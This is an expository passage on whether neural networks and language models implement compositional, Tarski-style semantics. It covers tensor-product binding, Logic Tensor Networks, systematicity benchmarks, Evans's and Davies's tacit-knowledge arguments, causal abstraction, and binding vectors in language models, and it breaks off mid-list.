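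Martin and Doumas confirmed this pattern in a simulation and compared it with human judgements in two behavioural experiments. People rated things like cacti and penguins as dissimilar in isolation but similar when they shared a role such as being fuzzy. Martin and Doumas conclude that human thought keeps variables independent of their values, and that neural systems using tensor products for binding can't approximate how people represent combinations.

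The effect could also matter for learning. Suppose a linear layer starts with all its weights at zero and learns to recognise that the fuzzy cactus is fuzzy. The usual training method, gradient descent, makes small adjustments to the weights that reduce error. Under this method, the weights end up proportional to the matrix for the fuzzy cactus, so the layer's response to the fuzzy penguin is zero. What it learned about "fuzzy" from the cactus does not carry over to the penguin, which is the sort of failure Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted.

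However, the objection applies to encodings in which the predicate is itself the role and is multiplied directly by its argument. In the encoding of friend(amber) above, friend and amber were both fillers, each bound to a position. Encoded that way, the fuzzy cactus has the rows (3,1) and (1,2), and the fuzzy penguin has the rows (3,1) and (2,−1). Their similarity is 9 + 1 + 2 − 2 = 10, all of which comes from the shared predicate. So the experiments count against one way of using tensor products to model human thought, but they don't show that every tensor product encoding has this defect.

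According to *Grounded learning for compositional vector semantics* (2024), Martin and Doumas think adding vectors is more faithful to how people combine concepts. Adding fuzzy to cactus gives (4,3), and adding it to penguin gives (5,0), so the similarity between fuzzy cactus and fuzzy penguin is 20. But addition alone can't distinguish a fuzzy cactus and a green penguin from a green cactus and a fuzzy penguin, because the four vectors have the same sum in both cases. A system that adds vectors therefore needs another way to keep the pairs apart, such as activating them at different times.

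### Networks with a semantics built in

Engineers can build a recursive semantics into networks, whether or not networks learn one. The simplest versions give a network's states truth values. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022), in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, describe a small network with units for three sentences, A, B and C, and a hidden unit that has no meaning of its own. Its connections encode that A is true, that A implies C, and that B implies C. If the network starts with only B and C on, it settles after two updates with only A, C and the hidden unit on. Of the three sentences, only A and C follow from what the connections encode.

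On their general definition, a network encodes a set of sentences if the states it settles into correspond, under a chosen mapping, to the situations in which those sentences are true. This is a precise account of how a network can represent logical knowledge, but in this example it doesn't cover the sentences' internal structure. If A were Tall(bryan) and B were Tall(dana), nothing in the network would reflect that both are about being tall.

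Logic Tensor Networks do have names, function symbols, predicates and quantifiers. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, call the interpretation of these symbols a "grounding". Unlike referential grounding, it links the symbols to arrays of numbers. The table compares this grounding with Tarski's definition, treating the arrays as vectors for simplicity.

| Symbol | Tarski's definition | Logic Tensor Networks |
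|---|---|---|
| Name | An object | A vector |
| Variable | One object under each assignment | A finite list of vectors |
| Function symbol | A function on objects | A function on vectors, which may be a neural network |
| Predicate | A set of objects | A function from vectors to degrees of truth between 0 and 1 |
| "For all" | Satisfaction by every x-variant | A kind of average over the list for x |

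Suppose the function for "Tall" returns 0.1 for Amber's vector, 0.9 for Bryan's, 0.2 for Christina's and 0.8 for Dana's. In the version that Badreddine and colleagues favour, the degree of "not F" is one minus the degree of F, and the degree of "F and G" is the product of the two degrees. So Tall(bryan) ∧ Tall(dana) has degree 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

A formula with one free variable gets a degree for each vector in the variable's list. If the function for "enemy" maps each person's vector to their enemy's, Tall(enemy(x)) has degrees 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 as "x" ranges over Amber, Bryan, Christina and Dana. A formula with two free variables gets a grid of degrees, one for each pair of values. These lists and grids serve the same purpose as Tarski's classes of assignments.

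For "for all", the system combines the degrees a₁ to aₙ by the formula

1 − (((1 − a₁)ᵖ + … + (1 − aₙ)ᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

where p is a number of at least 1 that the designer chooses. With p = 2, "everyone is tall" has a degree of about 0.39. As p increases, the result approaches the lowest degree in the list, which is 0.1.

All of this is compositional, because the degree of a formula depends only on the degrees of its parts and the rule that combines them. But it differs slightly from ordinary logic. For example, Tall(bryan) ∧ Tall(bryan) has a degree of 0.81, although Tall(bryan) alone has 0.9. The quantifier differs from ordinary logic even when every degree is 0 or 1. If only Bryan and Dana are tall, "everyone is tall" has a degree of about 0.29 when p = 2, so its negation has only 0.71, whereas Tarski's clauses make the negation true. This discrepancy disappears if "for all" takes the lowest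 degree. The system then gives the same truth values as Tarski's clauses, provided that all degrees are 0 or 1 and the domain is finite, with every member in the variables' lists.

Another limitation is that the system quantifies only over the examples in the lists, so "everyone is tall" could get a degree of 1 because the data left out all the short people. This resembles the problem Speaks described for defining "something" in terms of names.

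Logic Tensor Networks show that vectors can carry a full satisfaction definition. This doesn't refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, who could reply that the network only implements a symbol system, since the written formula determines which function is applied to which vector. The parts are in the formula, so the vector for friend(amber) need not contain the vector for amber. If the system has learned "friend" correctly, the vector for friend(amber) should be the vector for christina, amber's friend.

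### What training settles about names

Designers can fix some of these interpretations in advance and leave the rest to training. *LTNtorch* (2024), a software implementation, uses gradient descent to adjust the vectors for names and the networks for function symbols and predicates until a given list of sentences is as true as possible. Names might thus seem to acquire their reference from the sentences that contain them.

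Suppose the list names the friend and enemy of each of our four people and states who is tall. Training could make every sentence on the list true with only two vectors, v for both Amber and Christina and w for both Bryan and Dana. The function for "friend" would leave each vector unchanged, the function for "enemy" would swap them, and "Tall" would apply only to w. Amber's friend and Bryan's enemy would then both have Christina's vector, and everyone's height would be correct, but the system would not distinguish Amber from Christina.

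Adding the sentences "Amber is not Christina" and "Bryan is not Dana" rules this out. It doesn't rule out the swapped interpretations, because exchanging the vectors for amber and bryan, with matching changes to the functions and predicates, leaves every sentence's degree of truth the same. This also holds for sentences with quantifiers, since the order of the degrees in a list doesn't affect the result. Training therefore determines at most a pattern of relations among the vectors, not which vector is Amber's.

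A designer can prevent the swap by fixing a name's vector, for example by using the pixels of a photograph of Amber. The vector then has a causal connection to her, but that connection comes from the camera and the person who paired the photograph with the name, not from the training on sentences. *sLTN* (2026), a later version of the approach, likewise specifies which images the variables range over and which classifier interprets the function symbol "digit". It also interprets "=" between digits as a measure of similarity, so what counts as the same digit depends on the designers' choice too.

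### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

Most networks have no such semantics built in, so researchers usually test them by checking their answers. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, argue that this addresses a different question from the one Fodor and Pylyshyn raised. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, whereas the published benchmarks for systematicity mainly measure behaviour.

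*Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains what systematic representation would require. A system must compute the meanings of "Jo loves Sam" and "Sam loves Jo" using the same representations of Jo, Sam and loving, the same representations of the two grammatical roles, and the same functions for combining them. A system could give the right answers for both sentences without doing any of this.

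Benchmarks test different degrees of systematic behaviour. Vegner and colleagues sort them using three levels that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic system can handle new combinations of familiar words if each word appears in a position it also occupied in training. A quasi-systematic system can do the same for sentences with embedded clauses. A strongly systematic system can handle words in positions they never occupied in training. Hadley considered this third level closest to what people do.

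SCAN, a widely used benchmark, contains 20,910 commands made from 13 words. The network must translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three steps. In one version, researchers choose the training commands at random. Even when they withhold 98% of the commands from training, each test command that lacks "and" still appears in the training data about eight times on average, usually inside longer commands. Vegner and colleagues therefore suspect that this version tests only weak systematicity. A harder version presents one word only in isolation during training, then tests the network on longer commands that contain it. But Bastings and colleagues argued in 2018 that simple modelling tricks are enough to do well on SCAN, without structured representations.

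Failures can be misleading too. In the COGS benchmark, a network translates English sentences into logical formulas, and some of the sentences have more deeply nested clauses than any it saw in training. Wu and colleagues changed the format of the formulas without changing their meaning, and the same models did much better on these sentences, so the earlier failures were partly due to the notation. With large language models, outsiders also rarely know what was in the training text, so they can't tell whether a combination is new.

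Vegner and colleagues think that good performance on a well-designed test would be evidence of systematic representations, but that confirming they exist requires looking inside the network. Poor performance is harder to interpret, because a network may have systematic representations and fail to use them. In a 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, a transformer learned a task whose answers depended on several hidden variables. The researchers could decode these variables from its activations, but the transformer failed on unfamiliar combinations of them. It succeeded only after the researchers added a second network that took the decoded variables as input.

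## How a network could follow semantic rules that it never states

The transformer in Kobayashi's experiment had the right variables in its activations but did not combine them by a general rule. To ask whether other networks do, we need to know what it would mean for a network to follow a semantic rule that nobody wrote into it.

### Three ways to have a rule

The philosopher Martin Davies distinguished three relations between a system and a rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies them to language models. An example is the rule that friend(t) denotes the friend of whomever t denotes. A system knows this rule explicitly if it stores a statement of the rule and looks it up when needed. Expert systems such as Cyc do this with a database of hand-written facts and rules. A system merely conforms to the rule if its answers agree with it, however the system produces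 them. Tacit knowledge is the intermediate case, in which the system stores no statement of the rule, but the causes of its answers have the structure that the rule describes.

Someone who objects that networks lack an "explicit recursive semantics" could be denying any of these, and some of those denials matter more than others.

Most networks probably have no part that states the semantic rules, but this is a weak objection to the idea that they follow such rules. A system that stores a rule also needs a mechanism to read and apply it. If every such mechanism had to look up a further rule first, the system could never start. So even a system with explicit rules follows some rules that it doesn't state. If a language model can print Tarski's clauses on request, that doesn't show that it uses them to work out who the enemy of Amber's friend is.

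We learn very little about a system, however, from the fact that it conforms to a rule. Budding imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears mean a dog, but it may also conform to a rule about the shape of the pupils. A picture of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils could show which rule fits the network's behavior. Even then, that rule would describe what the network does without explaining why.

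### Representations that match a rule

Some researchers ask for conformity in a network's vectors as well as in its answers. They use the idea of a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure in the way that Montague's equation requires of meaning. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, applies the same requirement to learned representations. Let f(x) be the vector that a network produces for an input x with parts x₁ and x₂. The representation is compositional if there is an operation ∗ on vectors such that, for all such inputs,

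f(x) = f(x₁) ∗ f(x₂).

Researchers often don't know which vectors represent the parts, and the equation rarely holds exactly. Andreas therefore proposes a measure called tree reconstruction error. The researcher specifies the parts of each input, then chooses an operation for combining vectors, such as addition, and a way to measure distance. A computer searches for a set of vectors, one for each of the simplest parts, whose combinations come closest to the network's actual vectors. The error is the average remaining distance, which is zero if and only if the equation holds exactly.

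Suppose, for simplicity, that a network represents each term by a single number. It gives friend(amber) the number 1, friend(bryan) 2, enemy(amber) 4 and enemy(bryan) 5. If we set friend to 0, enemy to 3, amber to 1 and bryan to 2, adding the parts reproduces all four numbers, so the error is zero. If the network had given enemy(bryan) the number 9 instead, these parts would miss it by 4, and the average error over the four terms would be 1, the lowest possible with any choice of parts.

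Andreas used the measure to follow a network during training. The network was given two pictures of digits that illustrated a concept, such as an 8 on a black background, and had to classify whether another picture was an example of the same concept. The error first rose and then fell, as did an estimate of how much information the vectors carried about the pictures (the correlation across ten training runs was 0.70). Andreas considers this consistent with the hypothesis that networks develop compositional representations as they discard irrelevant information. However, the error was also low at the start, when the vectors carried little information. A network that gives every input the same vector has zero error, so a low error is evidence of compositionality only if the vectors also distinguish the inputs.

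Whether a network counts as compositional also depends on which operation is assumed to combine its vectors. Suppose that the vectors stand for people, as Tarski's clauses would lead us to expect, so that friend(amber) has the same vector as christina. If amber and christina are each other's friends and the operation is addition, friend plus amber must equal christina, and friend plus christina must equal amber. Adding friend twice then changes nothing, so friend must be zero, and amber and christina must have the same vector. A network that follows the clauses perfectly but gives the two people different vectors would therefore count as imperfectly compositional. If "friend" instead multiplies a person's vector by a matrix, both equations can hold exactly.

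Allowing every operation doesn't solve the problem because, as Andreas points out, some operation always gives an error of zero if each input has its own analysis into parts. In the example with the number 9, the equation is satisfied by an operation that merely lists the right number for each pair, including 9 for enemy and bryan.

### Why compositionality alone excludes so little

The same problem arises for meanings because of a theorem that Zadrozny proves in *From compositional to systematic semantics*. As stated in Lappin and Zadrozny's *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, the theorem is that every meaning function m has a counterpart μ that is a homomorphism and from which the old meaning can be recovered, so that the new meaning μ(E) of an expression E determines its old meaning m(E).

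A simpler construction than Zadrozny's shows why such a result is possible. Suppose the new meaning of an expression is a pair made up of the expression itself and its old meaning. Two new meanings can then be combined by joining their expressions and looking up the old meaning of the result. This works even if friend(amber) originally denoted the Eiffel Tower and friend(bryan) the number seven. In *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, Zadrozny draws the similarly odd consequence that one could assign meanings to the letters of the alphabet, as the cabalists wanted, so that the ordinary meaning of every sentence depended on the meanings of its letters.

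The logician Dag Westerståhl replied in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality* (1998). He observes elsewhere that the supposed proofs start with one semantics and define another that satisfies the principle. That doesn't make the original semantics compositional, which matters if we have already decided that terms denote people. Since friend(amber) and christina both denote Christina, compositionality requires friend(friend(amber)) and friend(christina) to denote the same person. If a system took the first to denote Dana and the second to denote Amber, no function from people to people could account for both. The pairing trick gives friend(amber) and christina different new meanings, so this test never applies.

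Lappin and Zadrozny answer their critics by questioning why semanticists value compositionality. They think people wrongly assume that a theory must be compositional to connect the meanings of expressions systematically with the meanings of their parts. Zadrozny made the principle informative again by requiring the meaning function to belong to a restricted class, which someone has to choose. He found a simple grammar for which no semantics in his chosen class is compositional.

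### Simplicity as a safeguard

Zadrozny later proposed defining compositional semantics as the simplest semantics that obeys the principle of compositionality. In *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) instead use simplicity to give a network's representations a graded score. They want the score to be low when the mapping from parts to wholes is arbitrary, as it is for idioms like "kicked the bucket".

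Elmoznino and colleagues start from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They assume that the shortest program for a compositional set of vectors describes each vector with a "sentence" of discrete symbols. These symbols are whichever ones compress the vectors best, and they need not be words of a human language. The program therefore has to specify the language, the sentences, a function that turns sentences into vectors (which they call the semantics), and corrections for the function's errors. The score is the length of the whole program divided by the length of the parts still needed once the sentences are given, which are the semantics and the corrections.

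Suppose, with invented figures, that the language and the sentences take 1,000 bits, the semantics 100 and the corrections 100. The score is 1,200 divided by 200, or 6. If the semantics were an arbitrary list that took 5,000 bits, the score would be 6,100 divided by 5,100, or about 1.2. A network that gave every input the same vector would need almost no bits for its sentences, so it would also score close to 1. Both cases therefore score low under this definition, although they count as compositional under Andreas's measure.

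Nobody can compute the score exactly, because finding the shortest program would require an impossibly large search. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that standard deep learning tools can estimate it, and they give an easier version for when the researcher already knows the sentences. An estimate may depend on how good the search was, so a low score could mean the researchers missed a simple rule.

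For both measures, the "meaning" of an input is a vector, not a person or a city, so neither provides evidence about what the vectors refer to. Their scores also don't depend on how the network produces its vectors. If an engineer built a lookup table of the vectors that a well-structured network computes for a set of inputs, the table would get the same score as the network, even though it never combines anything.

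### Evans's hundred sentences

Evans's two speakers differ in just this way. One learned what each word contributes, and the other learned a list of sentences. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) sets out a theory of meaning that would describe each speaker. Both theories give the same truth conditions for a hundred sentences. The list theory has a hundred axioms, one for each sentence. The structured theory has ten axioms specifying whom the names denote, ten specifying what satisfies the predicates, and one rule of combination, that a sentence is true if and only if the object its name denotes satisfies its predicate. If "a" denotes John and "F" applies to bald things, "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.

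Evans did not think that speakers believe the axioms of either theory. He compared speakers to a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. A person who believes that a food is poisonous might avoid it, hide it from their children or serve it to an enemy, depending on what they want. The rat only avoids it, so saying that the rat "believes" the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that it avoids the food. A speaker's grasp of the axiom for "a" is like the rat's attitude to the food, because the speaker uses it only to understand sentences that contain "a".

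Evans instead took the structured theory to describe the causes of a speaker's understanding. On his account, tacit knowledge of the structured theory requires twenty internal states, one for each word. Two of these states help explain how the speaker responds to any given sentence, and each state helps explain the responses to ten sentences. Tacit knowledge of the list theory requires a hundred separate states.

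The two kinds of speaker respond differently to change. A structured speaker who forgets "a" loses ten sentences, whereas damage to one state of the list speaker removes only one. Evans's test with a new name also helps distinguish them.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post about this debate, concludes that tacit knowledge in Evans's sense "isn't any form of knowledge", since it has no connection with a speaker's reasons. That may be correct, but the question here is whether a network's causal processes have the structure of a recursive semantics, and they could have it even if the network knows nothing.

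### The mirror constraint

Davies developed Evans's idea into the mirror constraint, under which a theory of meaning should have the same structure as the causes of the speaker's abilities. If the theory uses one axiom to derive ten truth conditions, the speaker should have one state that helps to cause the ten corresponding abilities.

He also found a case in which patterns of loss are misleading. As the blog post describes it, a speaker stores a hundred truth conditions separately, in the cells of a ten-by-ten grid. Each cell needs two nutrients, one supplied along its row and one along its column. If a row's nutrient runs out, the speaker forgets all ten sentences that contain a particular name. Evans expected this pattern from a structured speaker, but here it occurs in a speaker who has only a list.

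Davies attributed the problem to the supply of nutrients, which isn't sensitive to the information in the cells. He therefore added a test of revision. If the structured speaker comes to think that "a" denotes Harry instead of John, all ten sentences with "a" change their truth conditions. In the grid, changing the content of one cell leaves the other nine unchanged.

| What happens | List | Grid with shared nutrients | Structured theory |
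|---|---|---|---|
| One state or nutrient fails | 1 sentence lost | 10 sentences lost | 10 sentences lost |
| One stored item about "a" changes | 1 sentence changes | 1 sentence changes | 10 sentences change |
| The speaker hears a new name in one sentence | 1 sentence learned | 1 sentence learned | 10 sentences learned |

Revision can also reveal whether a speaker has a general rule of combination. A third theory builds the rule into each predicate, for example by saying that "F" joined to any name is true if and only if the name's bearer is bald. The truth conditions stay the same, but changing one predicate's copy of the rule should alter only the ten sentences containing that predicate, whereas changing a general rule should alter all hundred.

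The blog post questions whether revision settles the matter, since another example like the nutrients might pass this test too. That can't be ruled out. Still, an imitation would have to change ten stored truth conditions in a coordinated way whenever one of them changed. The more kinds of revision it could coordinate, the harder it would be to say how it differed from a speaker who had a state for each word.

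### Wright's objections

Wright doubts that this kind of evidence supports a theory about meaning. One could keep the list of a hundred truth conditions and add that a single brain state helps to explain the speaker's understanding of every sentence containing "a". That would describe the causes just as well without mentioning what "a" denotes. According to the blog post, the philosopher Alexander Miller responds that if a theory counts as satisfactory only when it yields the meanings of sentences, it is a theory of meaning whatever its axioms are about.

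Another objection to Wright is that his addition predicts too little. It implies that the ten sentences containing "a" depend on a common state, but not how their truth conditions will change if that state changes. Wright could add that if the state for "a" becomes like the one for "b", the speaker will treat each sentence with "a" like the matching sentence with "b". But if "a" comes to stand for someone who has no name in the language, the list contains no matching sentences, whereas the structured theory still predicts all ten truth conditions. Such changes give some reason to prefer axioms about denotation, though they leave open what makes the state about that person.

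Wright also notes that Evans's account has twenty states for twenty-one axioms. On that account, anyone with the right dispositions for names and predicates already understands how names and predicates combine, so the rule of combination has nothing left to describe. He sees a related circularity in how Evans defines the states. Knowing what "a" denotes is a disposition to judge sentences correctly if one knows the predicates, and knowing a predicate is a disposition to judge sentences correctly if one knows the names. Wright grants that this matches how we ordinarily think of understanding words, but he wants each disposition to have an independent description.

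Both objections are less serious for networks than for people, because researchers can identify a network's state by its location and activation before they know what it does. They can also look for a mechanism that contributes to all hundred sentences, which would correspond to the missing twenty-first state.

Wright's own proposal is closer to how researchers study networks. He compares a theory of meaning to an explanation of how pigeons find their way home. A theorist first writes a program that would get a pigeon home from the information its senses provide, then investigates whether pigeons embody such a program. Wright sees no reason for each axiom to correspond to exactly one physical state. This fits networks better than Evans's twenty states do, since a network may spread one rule over many layers or use the same weights for several rules.

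### Removing parts of a network and editing them

Davies himself denied that networks of the usual kind could have tacit knowledge. He thought tacit knowledge requires all inputs of the same semantic type to share a property that makes the system process them alike. But a network's pattern of activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from its pattern in "a cup of coffee". If so, no shared pattern ensures that the network processes the two alike. Fodor and McLaughlin similarly objected that the parts recoverable from a network's representations have no causal effect.

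Budding thinks Davies's requirement is too strong. She argues that a language model only needs to give similar inputs similar vectors, since these will tend to cause similar processing. She may be conceding more than she needs to, because repeated uses of "coffee" in a transformer do share a vector until the context changes it, though synonyms never do. It would take experiments to find out whether the later processing has a common cause.

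Her main evidence comes from work on GPT-J, an early language model, that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They disrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them bit by bit to find which ones brought the answer back. Perceptrons in the middle layers were especially important. The researchers then edited the weights of one of these so that, for example, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. The new location also appeared in answers to rephrased questions, while most unrelated answers stayed the same.

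This is a test of revision, and Budding reasonably treats it as preliminary evidence that many answers have a common cause. But it differs somewhat from the pattern Evans described, because the rephrased questions all concern one fact, where the Eiffel Tower is. The experiment resembles changing one of the hundred sentences and finding that its paraphrases change too. If the researchers had changed what "Eiffel Tower" contributes, the model's answers about the tower's height and builder should have changed as well. Budding adds that the edits sometimes failed to generalise or affected unrelated answers. A later study by Hase and colleagues found that edits in other places worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether the restoring method had located the cause.

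In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) removed parts of networks to test whether different parts handle different conditions in a rule. Each of their image puzzles contains four pictures, three of which follow a rule, and the network has to find the odd one out. In one version, the rule is that one shape is inside another and touches it. A network could solve this by checking for "inside" and "touching" separately, or by comparing each picture with a stored template for the combination.

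After training a network on the full task, the researchers froze its weights and searched for a small subset of them that could check for "inside" on its own. They tested this subset on puzzles in which the odd picture broke only the "inside" part of the rule, and on puzzles in which it broke only the "touching" part. If the network has a separate procedure for "inside", the subset should do better on the first kind of puzzle, and deleting it from the full network should harm performance on the first kind more than on the second. If the network uses a combined template, neither test should show a difference.

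Lepori and colleagues used three rules for images, each combining two of the properties "inside", "touching" and "number". They trained three kinds of image network three times each, and every network solved its full task with over 99% accuracy. They also gave a small version of the language model BERT puzzles with four sentences. The rules in these puzzles concerned grammatical agreement, such as requiring both the subject and the verb to be singular. Many of the networks had separable procedures, though most did not divide the task perfectly. Language models first trained on ordinary text divided it more consistently.

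The search for a subset is a kind of training, so it might produce a procedure for "inside" that the network never uses. The deletion test guards against this. Deletion alone would be open to Davies's objection, because a network might need certain weights for "inside" in the way the grid needs its nutrients. But the subset could solve "inside" puzzles by itself, while no nutrient could evaluate a sentence. Together, the two tests are good evidence that some networks break a task into parts without built-in rules. However, the tasks are very simple. Each combines two checks with "and", and none applies a rule to its own output.

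### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a more general method that compares a network with a complete hypothesis about the steps it takes. The researcher writes the hypothesis as an algorithm with one or more intermediate values. For enemy(friend(amber)), the algorithm might find and store Amber's friend, Christina, then find Christina's enemy, Bryan. The researcher also chooses a part of the network that may encode who the friend is.

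The test then makes the same replacement in the algorithm and in the network. We run each on enemy(friend(amber)), where the stored person is Christina, and on friend(friend(bryan)), where it is Dana. We then rerun the first input, replacing the stored person with the one from the second run. The algorithm now finds the enemy of Dana, who is Amber. If the network also answers "Amber", it passes the trial. Both original terms denote Bryan, so the network can't pass by repeating either of its earlier answers. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of trials in which the network agrees with the algorithm.

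This is a demanding version of the revision test, because the replacement has to produce the right answer for every combination. Researchers rarely find the stored person in a handful of neurons, so they usually train a map that rewrites the network's vector in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the intermediate value. They replace the values of those coordinates, run the map in reverse, and let the network continue. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This choice reflects the hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions.

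### Maps that can make any algorithm fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what happens without that restriction. They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves a task passes the test for any algorithm that solves it. Their proof assumes that

- one could number all the possible inputs,
- different inputs produce different vectors at every layer,
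- at every layer, some vector leads to each possible output,
- the network is large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps, and
- the network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

The idea behind the result closely resembles the pairing trick for meanings. Since each input produces a distinct vector, a complex enough map can identify the whole input from that vector, run the algorithm and write the intermediate value into the chosen coordinates. After a replacement, the reverse map can supply a vector that makes the rest of the network produce the required answer. A network that had memorised the referents of all sixteen terms like enemy(friend(amber)) could thus appear to find the friend first and then the enemy, even though the map was computing the intermediate step. The test therefore could not distinguish between Evans's two speakers.

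Experiments suggest that this worry also applies in practice. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, a small trained network matched the expected algorithms well in its early layers but much less well in the third. With complex maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Even networks with random weights reached a match of over 80%. The match with a third algorithm stayed at about 50% with all the maps, apparently because even the complex map was too small for it.

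The researchers also tested language models from the Pythia series, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet complex maps perfectly aligned untrained models of every size with an algorithm that solves it. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most complex map gave almost perfect alignment scores from the start of training. With linear maps, the alignment score rose roughly as the model's performance did.

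### Restricting the maps

Unrestricted maps make the test uninformative, so researchers have to restrict them, usually by allowing only linear maps. The Pythia results seem to favour this choice, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some concepts non-linearly. A linear map could miss those concepts, so failure with one does not show that a network lacks the algorithm. Success is not conclusive either, because linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the solution.

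Researchers could also report how accuracy increases with the map's complexity and prefer algorithms that fit the network with a simple map. This resembles Elmoznino and colleagues' use of simplicity. However, nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy is worth. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers argued over the same trade-off for probes and never resolved it. As a precaution, researchers can fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. If the map succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is not evidence of what that network learned.

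For our question, the most useful restriction is to test the map on words it has not encountered. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, its accuracy was low. This is Evans's new-name test, applied to the map instead of the speaker. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that it can be learned from some examples and used on others. Their maps did generalise to new sentences when the names were familiar, so the result depends on what is held back from training. A map may also fail on new names because it has memorised its examples, even if the network has a general rule.

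A recursive semantics allows a stricter test of the same kind. Because friend(amber) and christina refer to the same person, the rule for function symbols gives them the same contribution to any longer term. A map that reads off the person from one should therefore work on the other, and should still work when the result becomes the input to a further function. A researcher could train the map only on names and short terms, then use it unchanged to make replacements inside longer ones. A large enough map could memorize its training terms, but that would not help it with the longer ones.

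## Whether language models bind values to variables

The term enemy(friend(amber)) denotes Bryan under every assignment, so a network could compute its referent without tracking any variable. But the referent of friend(x) depends on whom "x" stands for, so to follow Tarski's clauses for such terms, a network would need a temporary record of each variable's value.

AI researchers use "binding" to mean the link, within one text, between a variable or entity and its value. A model can learn during training that Paris is the capital of France, but it can get the fact that box A holds an apple only from the prompt. Researchers look for a record of such bindings in the model's activations, because the weights stay the same from one text to the next.

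### What would count as an assignment

A record inside a network would work like an assignment if it met three conditions:

- A change to one variable's value leaves the values of the others as they were.
- The link works in the same way whichever variable and value it connects.
- Any later expression that contains the variable can use its value.

Being able to change one value at a time matters most for the quantifier "for all", because Tarski's clause for it compares assignments that differ in a single variable.

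Most of the experiments use names or boxes instead of letters such as "x". In logic, "Alice lives in France" states a fact about the person "Alice" denotes, rather than giving a variable the value France. Such facts belong to the structure, like the table of friends and enemies. The model's task is similar, though, because it has to store a link that holds only in this text and find the value again when a question contains the name. A mechanism that does this for names could probably do it for "x" too, but these experiments don't test that directly.

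### Binding vectors

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. To answer "Bangkok" for Bob, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France.

Their hypothesis is that the model gives each pair a tag, which they call a binding ID, and adds a vector for the tag to the vectors of both words. If f and g stand for the parts that identify the words, and b and c for the tags, the four vectors are

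Alice: f(Alice) + b₁, France: g(France) + c₁,

Bob: f(Bob) + b₂, Thailand: g(Thailand) + c₂.

When a question mentions Bob, the model looks up the country whose tag corresponds to Bob's. Each word keeps its own vector, and the tags record who lives where. This solves a problem with Martin and Doumas's proposal to combine concepts by adding vectors, since a single sum of all four words' vectors would not record the pairs.

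To test the hypothesis, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between c₂ and c₁ by averaging over 500 texts. They added it to the vector for the first country and subtracted it from the vector for the second. This should swap the two tags, so the model, LLaMA-30B, should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

| Tags exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
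|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The names' | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

"Correct" here means matching the original text, so a score near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of tags restores the original pairs, and the model's accuracy recovered. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Feng and Steinhardt made new tags by mixing existing ones in various proportions. The new tags usually worked if they were far enough apart, so unlike the variables of a formal language, the tags do not form a fixed list. When two tags were close together, the model's accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing between two people. A model may therefore run out of tags it can distinguish, which cannot happen with the unlimited variables of a formal language.

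Feng and Steinhardt built on this result with Stuart Russell in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024). Given a text in which Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, their method extracts the propositions WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from the activations. The philosopher David Chalmers explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) how the method uses the structure of a proposition. Ordinary probes first identify concepts, such as a name and a country. A further probe then checks which concepts share values in the part of the vector space that carries the tags, and joins them into a proposition.

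The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations with the same content, which suggests that the tags don't depend on a particular wording. However, the probes choose from a finite list of predicates and properties that the researchers fixed in advance. They read off simple facts, expressed by the kind of formula that Tarski's clause F1 covers.

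### How a model finds the value again

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Nikhil Prakash and his co-authors call the way models retrieve bound information a "lookback". When a model reads a pair, it puts information about both members in the vector of the second. Attention can later use one member to find the other.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, traced this process in CodeLlama-13B, an open model for writing code. Suppose that the prompt puts a watch into Box 1 and ends with "Box 1 contains the". Four groups of attention heads do most of the work:

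1. In the early layers, heads at the earlier mention of Box 1 read the phrase around it and record where the watch comes in the text.
2. In the middle layers, heads at the final mention of Box 1 look back to the earlier one and copy this record.
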